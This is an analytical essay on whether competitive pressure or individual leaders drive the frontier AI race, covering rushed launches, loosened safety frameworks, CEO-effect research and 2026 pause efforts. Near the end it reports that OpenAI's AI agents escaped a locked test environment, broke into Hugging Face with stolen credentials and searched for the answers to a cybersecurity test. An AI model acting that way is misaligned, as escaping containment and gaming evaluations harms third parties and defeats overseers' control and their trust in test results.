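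Meta was under the same pressure. Its employees circulated memos urging the company to approve AI products faster, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023), whose report drew on six current and former employees of Google and Meta.

Pichai ran Google before and after ChatGPT, so a change of leader can't explain the change of policy. The threat to Google's search business, which brought in $149 billion a year, had changed. Google's earlier caution had also suited that business, because advertising brought in more than 80% of the company's revenue and people who get a full answer from a chatbot have little reason to click on an ad. Once another company offered a chatbot, Google would lose some of those clicks whether or not it held back, and an executive could have seen that without any particular fear of OpenAI.

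Hassabis did sound alarmed. About five months later, he told Mallaby "This is wartime" and said that OpenAI and Microsoft had "parked the tanks on the lawn". He said this as events were happening, so it is better evidence of his feelings than a later recollection would be. But Google had declared the code red months earlier, and Pichai, not Hassabis, was directing the response. Mallaby's conclusion is closer to the structural view. He writes that once consumers had embraced ChatGPT, "the incentives for gradualism crumbled".

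### GPT-4o and the day before Google's conference

OpenAI unveiled GPT-4o, a model that could talk and interpret images, on May 13, 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference opened. *Before Mira Murati's surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled its o1 model* (Kahn, Goldman and Hays, 2024) reported that OpenAI knew Google would present new AI features at the conference and chose its date to draw attention away from them. The article's anonymous sources were current and former employees and others familiar with the company.

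One source said the safety teams had only nine days to assess the model and worked more than 20 hours a day. The teams asked Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, for more time. She had sometimes delayed earlier launches at their request, but this time she said the date couldn't move.

*The Washington Post* had reported much the same three months earlier, in an article that the *Sun Journal* also ran. Three people said that OpenAI's leaders had set the launch date and that staff felt pressure to rush the tests for catastrophic risks. Before the testing began, OpenAI had already invited employees to a launch party. Testers then shortened the testing to a week.

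A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, which ran those tests, gave the *Post* a milder account. He said a week was enough to complete them, although the timing was "squeezed". The team had rehearsed and had booked human evaluators in several cities. In April it had also agreed a fallback with Murati: if the results were alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of the model that had already been tested. He said the team agreed afterwards not to do it that way again. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process".

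The two newsrooms and OpenAI's employee therefore agree that the testing was compressed, but disagree about how this affected its quality. According to Kahn and colleagues, the tests were not fully finished or checked by launch day, and a researcher later found that GPT-4o seemed to exceed OpenAI's limit on a model's ability to change people's minds. Under OpenAI's rules, a "high" score for persuasion would have barred the release. OpenAI replied that the later tests were flawed and that the correct rating was "medium". It also said that only its safety and readiness processes decided its launch dates.

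Lawsuits against OpenAI go further. One, described by the Los Angeles Times (2025), alleges that Altman brought the date forward to compete with Google, which "made proper safety testing impossible". Tech Justice Law Project's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that Altman feared OpenAI was falling behind and personally overruled his safety team. These remain allegations, and the second complaint repeats a quotation about the party from the *Post*, so it isn't fully independent of that reporting. The lawsuits concern harm to vulnerable users, while the preparedness team was looking for dangers such as help with biological weapons, so more time for its tests might not have shown how GPT-4o would respond to someone in distress.

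The need to impress investors can hurry a model's release, as a rival's launch can. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model designed for reasoning, although many staff thought it wasn't ready. A source told Kahn and colleagues that Altman insisted on speed largely to convince investors that OpenAI was still ahead, during a funding round of up to $7 billion. The team that normally refines a model before its release was still working on o1 weeks after it came out. Two members of the board's safety committee said that o1 had gone through rigorous evaluation.

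OpenAI now generally spends less time testing its models. GPT-4 was tested for six months and o3, a successor to o1, for days, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised in The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. Sources attributed this to competition with Meta, Google and xAI. OpenAI explained it by saying that automated tests struck a good balance, as reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. If automated tests now do much of the work, the number of days is a poor measure of thoroughness. But people involved in the testing also complained that it was less thorough and had too few resources, which automation doesn't explain.

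### OpenAI's own "code red"

At the start of December 2025, three years after ChatGPT alarmed Google, Altman declared a "code red" of his own in response to Google's Gemini, as Goldman (2025) reported in *Sam Altman declares 'Code Red' as Google's Gemini surges*. OpenAI would put ChatGPT first for several weeks, according to a *New York Times* report reposted by The Lowdown Blog (2025). Any chief executive would have wanted to defend ChatGPT, which was the company's main source of revenue even though only about 6% of its 800 million users paid for it.

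The phrase suggests a bigger change of plan than the evidence supports. The *Times* noted that Altman often sends memos to rally staff. OpenAI released a new model, GPT-5.2, later that month. Curry (2025), in *OpenAI Fast-Tracks New 'Garlic' AI Model*, cited reports that a model code-named Garlic might come out earlier than planned, but thought it could be either GPT-5.2 or a later model. Either way, GPT-5.2 launched so soon after the memo that OpenAI can at most have hurried the last stages of its development.

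Competition may also affect what a company trains a model to do. In *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, ziyunli quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that Altman's memo referred to signals from users, such as which of two answers they prefer. OpenAI had trained GPT-4o heavily on such preferences. People liked the result, but early versions did little better on internal tests of science and reasoning. A company trying to win users back from a rival has a reason to train its model to please them. A model can pass every test for catastrophic risk and still flatter people in ways that harm some of them. There is no good evidence yet on whether the code red had this effect.

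### Rules that mention rivals

Some safety frameworks describe in advance how a company may react to its competitors. These rules are useful evidence because the company wrote them and outsiders can hold it to them.

OpenAI's April 2025 *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says that if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI would first have to "rigorously confirm" that the risks had changed and judge that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also announce the adjustment publicly and keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective".

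The argument for such a clause is that one company's strict safeguards prevent less harm once the same dangerous abilities are available elsewhere. But the clause also lets the least careful developer influence how careful everyone else has to be. Suppose safeguards are scored from 0 to 1, OpenAI's are at 0.8 and a rival releases a dangerous model with safeguards of 0.3. OpenAI could drop to 0.4 and still be more protective than the rival. Only the condition about overall risk could prevent this, but OpenAI could argue that the rival had already done most of the damage, and OpenAI itself would decide whether that argument was sound.

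Fortune (2025) reported that Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, was among those who commented on the clause. According to Fortune, the revision also made previously mandatory testing for disinformation voluntary. The disputed GPT-4o result concerned persuasion, a closely related ability. Rivals weren't OpenAI's only stated reason for the revision. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also explains that safeguards for stronger models would take more planning and coordination. In 2026 the company said the framework was still "the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks (OpenAI).

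In February 2026, Anthropic narrowed its promise to delay models that could pose catastrophic risks. Under the revised policy, quoted in Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, it would delay development and release as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Amodei later defended the changes as necessary for flexibility.

OpenAI's clause applies when a rival is careless, but in the sentence Axios quotes, Anthropic's promise lapses when any rival is close, even a careful one. Someone who raced only because competitors were reckless would not need an exception for careful ones. The wording fits better with a fear of losing the lead, or with Amodei's belief that a careful company has much more influence when it is ahead. The condition for the promise to hold is also demanding. Five months later, Anthropic led OpenAI by one point on Artificial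 Analysis' index, which few people would call a significant lead.

Even so, a company doesn't have to continue just because a rule allows it to. Anthropic delayed a training run in November 2026, when its lead was still narrow.

Tegmark told Axios that all the companies "succumb to the incentives", and that Anthropic was the most striking case because it had talked so much about safety. He also blamed the companies for those incentives, arguing that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed governments to turn their voluntary promises into law.

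### Claude Opus 5 after Kimi K3

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. A few days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which went to the top of Artificial Analysis' index. Google also released new models, including Gemini 3.6 Flash. The economist Marco Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, mentions speculation that American companies keep trained models in reserve and release them when a competitor advances. He writes that this sequence of releases is consistent with such a strategy but that no public evidence confirms it.

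Kimi K3 ranked third, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and about level with Claude Opus 4.8, the model that Opus 5 replaced. Running all of Artificial Analysis' tests cost $2,437 with Kimi K3 and $3,753 with Opus 4.8, though Kimi K3 was much slower. So Anthropic had a commercial reason to improve its second line of models, but its first place was not in immediate danger.

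Investors don't seem to have thought so either. Between July 15 and 17, futures contracts tied to Anthropic's value fell by 1.8%, while shares in the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu fell by 17.1% and 35.1%. Taboga warns that the futures traded on thin markets and that other news affected prices that week. Within days, Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers because it couldn't serve them all, which limited how many customers it could win from rivals.

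The timing is weak evidence on its own. Earlier that month there had been four frontier launches in eight days, and at that pace almost any date Anthropic picked would have fallen within days of a rival's launch. Anthropic's releases do tend to come soon after other companies', but the sample is small. Anthropic's launch calendar from before July 16 would settle whether it changed the date.

Companies certainly have unreleased models. The same month, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model had broken out of a test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face (Fortune, 2026). But an unreleased model may still be in testing, or may be too dangerous or too expensive to sell. Taboga's caution is specifically about a company holding back a finished model until a competitor moves.

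### Models that companies held back

Anthropic's decision not to release its chatbot in 2022 is the clearest case of a company declining to go first. Helen Toner praised the decision in a paper she co-wrote in 2023, when she was on the board of OpenAI, a competitor, and had no obvious reason to flatter Anthropic. The paper argued that by waiting until another company had released a similar product, Anthropic had shown it was willing to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to provoke.

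Holding Claude back probably seemed a smaller sacrifice in 2022 than it does now, since even OpenAI's staff didn't expect a chatbot to be popular. Anthropic was also a young company and may have lacked the computing power to serve millions of people. It was willing to give up being first, but not to stay out of the market once others were in it. It released Claude in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT came out.

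In 2026 Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos, a model that had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in other people's software. It worked with leading cybersecurity companies to fix them, as Zvi Mowshowitz described in *OpenAI #16*. Selling the model to everyone would have given attackers the same ability before the flaws were fixed. Anthropic held the model back during a spring of intense competition, which counts against the idea that companies always release whatever they have. But withholding a model because it is too dangerous to sell is also good publicity, and the company can still use the model in its own research, so the restriction may slow its sales without slowing its progress.

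Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department is a different kind of counterexample. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The department cut its use of Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks, though it said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns. Axios took this as a sign that one company's refusal achieves little when another can step in. Yet Anthropic kept to its position after losing the work, and its app rose to the top of Apple's download chart in the following days, which suggests that restraint can sometimes win customers too.

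### Faster launches and weaker safety

Showing that a company launched early is much easier than showing that it launched something less safe. A launch date is public, and employees know whether it moved. Showing that safety suffered requires knowing which tests the company would otherwise have run, what they would have found and whether anyone would have acted on the results. There is good evidence that OpenAI compressed its tests of GPT-4o, but the only sign that it missed anything is a disputed score. Google had a written plan to accept more risk, but there is little evidence of how the plan affected any particular product.

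The cases above are also not a fair sample, because employees talk to reporters when a launch goes badly or they feel ignored, and few people would read an article about a company that finished its tests on time. Kahn and colleagues' long article describes the hurried launches of GPT-4o and o1 in detail but mentions Murati's earlier delays for safety testing in only one sentence. Zhang and colleagues counted 30 frontier releases in their sales data, but detailed accounts of a rush exist for only a few. Companies do sometimes change course when a rival moves, or when they think one is about to, but these cases can't show how often.

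| Case | Rival's move | What the company changed | Safety work | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | Expected chatbots, perhaps Anthropic's | Launched in two weeks instead of waiting for GPT-4 | Hurried red teaming; some safety staff unaware | Wish for feedback; belief in early release |
| Google, December 2022 | ChatGPT | Moved staff to AI products and planned more than 20 | Faster reviews and a lower bar for some products | Commercial threat to search |
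| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Google's conference | Fixed a launch date one day earlier | Tests squeezed into seven to nine days; effect disputed | Pressure to impress investors |
| OpenAI's framework, April 2025 | A possible unsafe release | Allowed itself to adjust its requirements | Weaker only if OpenAI uses the clause | Planning for stronger models |
| OpenAI, December 2025 | Gemini 3 | Put ChatGPT first; may have hurried a model | Unclear | Frequent memos of this kind |
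| Anthropic's policy, February 2026 | Rivals close behind | Promised to delay only with a significant lead | Weaker promise | Wish for flexibility |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Unknown | Unknown | A launch already planned for July |
| Anthropic's chatbot, 2022 | None until ChatGPT | Waited until a rival had gone first | More time before release | Low expected demand; limited computing power |
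| Claude Mythos, 2026 | Strong competition | Limited access to the model | Time to repair security flaws | Publicity; continued use inside the company |

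## Would different leaders have acted differently?

Google changed course after ChatGPT without changing its chief executive, but that doesn't show what another leader would have done. Management researchers have studied a version of that question since 1972. They measure the CEO effect, the share of the differences in companies' results that is associated with who runs them.

### Dividing up the differences

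Suppose companies keep 10% of their sales as profit on average. A good industry raises this margin by 2 percentage points, and a bad one lowers it by 2. A strong or weak company shifts it by 3 points, a good or bad leader by 2, and good or bad luck in a given year by 4. If each influence is equally likely to help or hurt, and they are independent, the variance of the margin (its average squared distance from 10%) is the sum of the squares of these four shifts.

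| Influence | Points added or taken away | Squared | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 2 | 4 | 12% |
| Company | 3 | 9 | 27% |
| Leader | 2 | 4 | 12% |
| Chance | 4 | 16 | 48% |

A company with a good leader earns 4 points more than the same company with a bad one, which is a lot when the average is 10. Leaders therefore matter more than a 12% share might suggest. The share also reflects only how much leaders differ from one another. If every leader in an industry would make the same reckless decision, the CEO effect on that decision would be zero, even if the decision did great harm.

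Researchers estimate how much leaders affect company performance from many years of accounts. They remove the differences between years, industries and companies, then attribute to leaders any results that shift consistently when the person in charge changes. Lieberson and O'Connor did this first, in 1972, using data on 167 American firms from 1946 to 1965. They found that leaders accounted for 14.5% of the variance in return on sales, according to Hambrick and Quigley's 2014 review of such studies, *Toward More Accurate Contextualization of the CEO Effect on Firm Performance*. Most later American estimates fell between 10% and 20%.

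The share of variance in company performance attributed to chief executives seems to have grown. In *Has the “CEO Effect” Increased in Recent Decades?*, Quigley and Hambrick (2015) studied 2,732 chief executives at 1,015 American firms over sixty years. The table shows how they divided the variance in return on sales. It omits the 2% to 3% attributed to the calendar year.

| | 1950–1969 | 1970–1989 | 1990–2009 |
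|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 38.7% | 10.2% | 3.7% |
| Company | 41.8% | 34.6% | 33.7% |
| Chief executive | 4.1% | 10.9% | 16.2% |
| Unexplained | 12.3% | 42.6% | 44.7% |

Industry once explained much of the variation in company profits and now explains very little, which counts against the view that the market dictates what companies do. But most of the share that industry lost went to unexplained variation, not to chief executives. The chief executives' share for the earliest period, 4.1%, is also far below the 14.5% that Lieberson and O'Connor found for nearly the same years. They counted every new president or chairman as a change of leader, and dividing a company's history among more people tends to make leaders look more important than they are.

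### When luck looks like leadership

A chief executive who serves four years and is lucky in three of them will look talented. In 2014, Markus Fitza tested how much this kind of luck matters. In real data on American companies, 17.7% of the variance in profits was associated with who was CEO. Fitza then replaced the profits with random numbers but kept the true record of who ran which company and when, and the figure was still 13.3%. Fitza concluded that only 3.9% to 5.0% of the variance clearly exceeded chance.

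Random numbers produce an apparent CEO effect because each extra leader gives the statistician another average to fit to the data. Quigley and Graffin (2017), in *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance*, repeated the random-number test with 3,627 chief executives at 1,399 firms and 20,348 yearly results. There were 2,228 more leaders than firms, so chance alone should produce an effect of about 2,228 divided by 20,348, or 10.9%. The effect in their random data was 11.0%.

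When Quigley and Graffin applied the standard statistical correction for this, the effect fell to zero in the random data but stayed at 13.0% in the real data. A method designed for leaders grouped within companies gave 21.8% for the real data and 0.1% for the random data. Fitza (2017) replied in *How much do CEOs really matter?* that under more realistic assumptions about chance, the effect of leadership is almost indistinguishable from luck, regardless of the method.

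The correction deals well with luck that changes from year to year, as Fitza's original random numbers did, but it is less convincing for luck that lasts. OpenAI's staff didn't expect ChatGPT to be a hit, but it has brought in revenue ever since. A researcher looking for consistent results under one leader would credit Altman with all of that revenue.

### Habits that follow a manager

Profit is also a poor measure of racing, since a leader can cut testing or hurry a launch without changing that year's profit margin. Bertrand and Schoar (2003), in *Managing with Style*, studied decisions instead. They followed about 500 top managers who had each worked for at least two of some 600 large American companies, and looked for habits that the managers kept when they changed companies.

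Adding the managers' identities to a model that already accounted for the company and the year increased the share of variance it explained by more than 4 percentage points on average. The increase was 5 points for research spending and 11 for acquisitions. Companies in the sample made about 0.7 acquisitions a year. A manager at the 25th percentile for effect on acquisitions lowered that number by 0.49, and one at the 75th percentile raised it by 0.44.

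Boards that had already decided to buy might have hired managers who were eager buyers. Bertrand and Schoar checked this by looking at the three years before each manager arrived, and found almost no sign of the manager's habits in that period. They still didn't claim that managers caused the changes, because companies don't choose managers at random.

Their finding has not held up well. Jarosiewicz and Ross (2023), in *Revisiting managerial “style”*, repeated the study and got mostly weaker results. They then randomly assigned managers to companies in the data, and these made-up careers gave results about as strong as the real ones. Much of the apparent style may therefore come from the statistical method.

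Laboratory experiments can assign managers to teams at random, which real companies don't do. In *How Do You Identify a Good Manager?*, Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned managers to several teams and found that the managers made a large difference to the teams' success. This is good evidence that managers can matter, but the teams had no investors to satisfy and no rival about to launch a better product.

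### Confidence and cash

Economists have studied overconfidence in chief executives much more than fear. They usually measure overconfidence using stock options, which let an executive buy company shares at a fixed price, typically for ten years. An executive's salary and reputation already depend on the company, so a cautious one would use the options early, sell the shares and invest elsewhere. Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate class chief executives as overconfident if they keep options until the final year even though the shares are worth at least 40% more than the fixed price. In *Behavioral CEOs* (2015), they classed about 40% of recent American chief executives as overconfident, compared with about 20% in their older data.

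Overconfident executives overrate their own projects and think that investors undervalue the company, so selling new shares seems too expensive to them. They therefore invest too much when the company has plenty of its own cash and hold back when it would have to raise money. Malmendier and Tate (2005), in *CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment*, found that investment at large American companies followed cash flow more closely under overconfident chief executives, particularly at companies that depended on selling shares.

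If that holds for AI, an overconfident leader would speed up Google or Meta the most, because they can pay for data centres with advertising revenue. The same leader at OpenAI or Anthropic should be reluctant to raise outside money, yet both companies have raised enormous sums. Perhaps their leaders aren't overconfident in this sense, or perhaps investors are so optimistic that even an overconfident founder thinks they are offering a fair price for shares.

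Keeping options may also be a sign of lower ability. Kaplan, Sorensen and Zakolyukina (2020), in *What Is CEO Overconfidence?*, compared this measure of overconfidence with detailed personality assessments of chief executives. Those who kept their options had many traits of overconfident people, but they also scored lower on general ability, and investment followed cash flow more closely under less able executives too.

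### Leaders whom investors can't remove

Leaders should matter most where they have the most freedom. Hambrick and Quigley note in their review that CEO effects are larger in American companies than in Japanese ones, and Lieberson and O'Connor found larger effects in fast-growing industries than in slow ones. *Managerial Style and Attention*, a theoretical paper by Dessein and Santos, suggests another reason to expect large effects in AI. In complex surroundings, managers can't attend to everything, so they concentrate on what they know best, and small differences between managers can lead to very different companies.

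Chief executives' influence also varies with ownership. *Does the CEO effect on performance differ in private versus public firms?* (Quigley, Chirico and Baù, 2021) compared large Swedish companies between 1997 and 2013. Chief executives accounted for 23.8% of the variance in return on assets at privately held companies and 16.6% at publicly traded ones. Among 174 pairs matched for industry, size and profitability, the figures were 27.6% and 16.4%. One likely reason is that private companies face less pressure from the stock market and regulators. But the study didn't separate founders from hired managers, and a private company's owners can also overrule its chief executive.

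Several AI leaders can draw on public investors' money while keeping much of the freedom of a private owner. Zuckerberg controls Meta and Musk controls SpaceX, while Anthropic's founders hold power as a group. Fortune reported in October 2026 that, under Anthropic's filing to go public, a trust elects most of the board. The seven cofounders hold a single share, through their own holding company, that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. They lose that vote if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days. Amodei therefore needs the support of his cofounders and the trust's directors.

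These arrangements allow a rough test of Stuart Russell's claim that investors would throw out any chief executive who slowed down. If that threat were the main cause of the race, Zuckerberg and Musk should be moving the slowest, since they are the hardest leaders to dismiss. Neither has slowed down. Meta has kept spending heavily while behind, and xAI received a failing grade in the Future of Life Institute's safety index. They may be racing because they want to, because they fear losing, or because customers would otherwise leave, but probably not to keep their jobs.

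### Four leaders who said they were worried

In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. He founded xAI the same month. In November xAI released its first chatbot, Grok, which was weaker than GPT-4, so Musk hadn't broken the letter's terms. But a pause at the frontier would have helped a newcomer catch up, and he had added another company to the race he wanted to halt. When he founded xAI, he was rich enough to wait, and no investor or customer was pressing the company, which didn't yet have a product.

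Hassabis had much less freedom and tried harder to create a brake. His biographer, Mallaby, described the attempt to Mounk in *Sebastian Mallaby on AI Safety and the Race for Superintelligence*. When Google bought DeepMind, Hassabis wanted an independent board to have the final say on releasing its AI. Google agreed, but the board met only once, in 2015. Musk, who was by then involved in OpenAI, chaired the meeting. DeepMind and Google then negotiated in secret for three years over another arrangement, called Project Mario. It failed because Google wouldn't give outsiders power over its technology.

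This is a good example of a company stopping a leader who wanted more restraint. Mallaby's sources include leaked documents and more than thirty hours of conversation with Hassabis, whom he clearly admires. He writes that Hassabis wants "scientific enlightenment, not money or power", in a passage quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*. Even in this generous account, Hassabis stayed and kept building after Google refused.

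Google DeepMind has since changed chief executives, which allows a rough comparison between leaders. Google released four models in seven weeks soon after Hassabis stepped down, but this doesn't show that he had been holding the company back. Google must have begun work on at least some of those models while he was in charge, and it was already trying to catch up.

Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati both left OpenAI in 2024 and started their own companies. Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, said its first product would be a safe superintelligence and it would sell nothing before then. It also planned to improve its technology as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead. By contrast, Murati's company, Thinking Machines Lab, launched a tool for customising existing open models in October 2025, before it had a frontier model of its own.

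All four responded to the danger by building AI, but they made different choices about what to release and when. Sutskever's case is the most useful because it shows that a founder could attract investors without competing to launch products. It is weaker evidence about speed, since a company that releases nothing can still be developing AI quickly, and outsiders cannot check.

### Five days without Altman

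OpenAI's board removed Altman on November 17, 2023. The company's nonprofit structure let the directors do this without asking investors. Two of them, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, testified at the 2026 trial. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports that former directors said they had acted because of a pattern of behaviour related to Altman's "honesty, candor and resistance to board oversight". Sutskever, who was also on the board, said he had been considering his concerns about Altman's leadership for about a year.

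Toner testified that the board often learned of important events at OpenAI from Twitter rather than from Altman, Big Technology reported. Murati, then the chief technology officer, said that Altman had undermined her and didn't always tell the truth. She also said he told her that a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, didn't need review by the company's deployment safety board. Altman testified that he believed he was trustworthy. Only Murati's claim about the safety review directly concerns speed, so the directors weren't simply trying to slow OpenAI down.

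Their choice of successor could still have had that effect. They first made Murati interim chief executive, then replaced her within days with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming service Twitch. Two months earlier, Shear had written on social media that if AI was developing at a speed of 10, it should slow to a 1 or 2. Had he stayed, his tenure might have shown whether a chief executive with that opinion could slow a leading AI company.

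Instead, nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which was ready to hire them. Sutskever signed their letter, although he had voted to remove Altman. Many employees stood to lose money, because they were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Altman returned after five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

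The board had the legal power to replace the chief executive, but it could not keep the company together without him. If Shear had stayed and ordered a slowdown, the staff could have continued the same work at Microsoft, which supports the structural view. But employees don't usually threaten to resign en masse over a boss they consider interchangeable, so Altman's influence over them was also one of the obstacles the board faced.

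The outcome may also have depended on Murati. She had talked to the directors before they acted, but according to Toner's deposition she wasn't interested in explaining this to her team. Toner said Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Toner has a motive to believe that the board's plan could have worked, but if she is right, one executive's decision over a weekend could have changed who ran OpenAI.

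### How the race may choose its leaders

Shear lasted a few days, Sutskever left six months later and Murati followed that autumn. Their departures suggest a way to reconcile the personal and structural views. Leaders' personalities may affect how fast companies move, while competition determines what kind of person gets to lead.

Suppose half of all AI founders are cautious and half are bold, and that 60% of the cautious ones and 90% of the bold ones survive each round of fundraising. After four rounds, 13% of the cautious founders and 66% of the bold ones are left, so about one surviving founder in six is cautious. The survivors' boldness would speed up the race, but replacing one of them with another survivor would probably change little.

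Ordinary promotion may work in a similar way. *Overconfidence, CEO Selection, and Corporate Governance* (Goel and Thakor, 2008) presents a model in which a board that wants only to maximise the company's value is still more likely to promote an overconfident manager than a rational one. Managers who take more risks produce more of the best results and more of the worst, and boards may mistake the winners' luck for skill. But in the model, boards also fire chief executives who are far too confident, as well as those who are far too timid.

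Real appointments fit this fairly well. *Governance, board inattention, and the appointment of overconfident CEOs* (2020) reports that companies hiring from within tend to pick the more confident candidate, especially if their directors are busy or hard to remove. In slides on the study, Banerjee, Dai and colleagues estimate that being one standard deviation more confident raises a candidate's chance of being chosen from 25% to 30%. This advantage is modest but could add up over several promotions.

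*Who shall succeed?* reports that boards tend to replace a chief executive who retires normally with someone equally confident, but after firing one, they tend to pick someone who is neither overconfident nor timid. OpenAI's directors also chose a very different kind of person after firing Altman, but the employees reversed the choice.

Wanting the job also affects who becomes a leader. Weidmann and colleagues found that people who wanted to be in charge managed worse than people assigned at random. They measured team performance, not caution, but the result is a reason to doubt that those who compete hardest to lead are the best leaders.

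The selection argument is circular if it counts leaders as bold just because they survived. Investors have backed people who promise caution. Safe Superintelligence raised $1 billion within months of its founding, and Anthropic became a leading company after its founders left OpenAI over safety. But investors seem unwilling to fund a founder who might decide not to build the technology at all. A proper test of the argument would compare founders who got money with those who gave up or were turned down, and nobody has published such a comparison for AI companies.

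### Five leaders and too many explanations

The studies of chief executives covered hundreds or thousands of people, and their findings can still be disputed. The AI race has about five prominent leaders. Suppose two of their companies were slower than the other three, and the leaders of those two were also the least fearful. Even if fear had nothing to do with speed, this match would have a 1 in 10 chance of occurring, because there are ten ways to pick two people out of five. Someone who tested ten unrelated traits, such as age, wealth or scientific training, would have a 65% chance of finding at least one perfect match.

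The strictest structural view is that anyone in the same position would race in the same way. Even a few companies could disprove this, because similar companies shouldn't then make opposite choices. In 2022 Anthropic held back its chatbot while OpenAI launched one, though the two had similar technology and worries. The contrast weakens the strict view, but it doesn't show that the leaders' characters made the difference, because OpenAI also had more money and computing power.

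Guesses about the leaders' personalities are weak evidence of whether different leaders would have acted differently. After Musk bid for OpenAI in 2025, Altman said that "probably his whole life is from a position of insecurity". Altman knows Musk well, but he was talking about a competitor who was suing him. People who have never met either man have even less to go on. The American Psychiatric Association has told its members since 1973 not to give a professional opinion on public figures they haven't examined, and commentators without psychiatric training have no better evidence.

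Leaders' public behaviour is also a performance, and business culture rewards some kinds of fear. Andrew Grove, who ran the chipmaker Intel, called one of his books *Only the Paranoid Survive*. An AI executive who tells staff that a rival is about to destroy the company may be terrified, or may have learned that saying this gets people to work weekends.

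## Does the race ease when leaders agree to slow down?

In the second half of 2026, the leaders of rival AI companies agreed in public that development should slow down. If they were racing because of one another, that agreement should have had some effect on the race. The four views of the race predict different responses to such an agreement, depending on how firm it is.

| View | A rival promises to slow down | Outsiders can check the promise | A rule binds every company |
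|---|---|---|---|
| The situation makes anyone race | Keep racing | Keep racing, unless cheating carries a penalty | Slow down |
| Fear and distrust | Keep racing, out of doubt | Slow down | Slow down |
| Racing for safety | Slow down if the rival has become careful | Slow down | Support the rule and slow down |
| The race is an excuse | Praise the promise and keep racing | Name another rival and keep racing | Fight the details of the rule |

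By early December, the rivals had not promised each other to slow down in a way outsiders could check, and no rule bound them all. The first column therefore applies, where three of the four views predict that the race goes on. Looking at what the companies gave up, and what prompted them, helps tell those three apart.

### The break-in and the July statement

Anthropic made the first offer in June, when it wrote that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) describes this as a market leader declaring itself ready to halt its most lucrative work if its competitors would too. These are the preferences of a player in an assurance game. But nobody had a way to verify a pause, so Anthropic could make the offer without having to act on it.

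On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment. The agents found a previously unknown security flaw, reached the open internet and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Hugging Face contained the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to OpenAI's own testing. Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", Axios reported.

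A week later, more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and speed it up beyond anyone's control. They wrote that each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that ...". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a slowdown, but didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the signers he had spoken to wanted the option of a pause, not a pause itself.

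Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed the frontier lab employees' open letter. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026) puts the share of staff who signed at 9.8% for Anthropic, 3.3% for OpenAI and 1.9% for Google and DeepMind. The staff totals come from LinkedIn, so the percentages are rough. Musk's AI company was conspicuously missing.

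The signers in effect endorsed the structural view, and one of them, Leo Gao of OpenAI, wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". They know the competitive pressure firsthand, but blaming it also excuses their own part in the race. Signing also carried little risk, since OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement and Altman said OpenAI had helped word it.

### OpenAI's August pause

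On August 18, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks. This is the stage after pretraining, in which a model attempts tasks and the training process rewards good results. The company's largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: the break-in and early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in OpenAI's safety framework.

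OpenAI had promised in that framework to pause development at the Critical level. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that OpenAI had never before paused development over safety. OpenAI said the new security measures caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power used by the work it covered.

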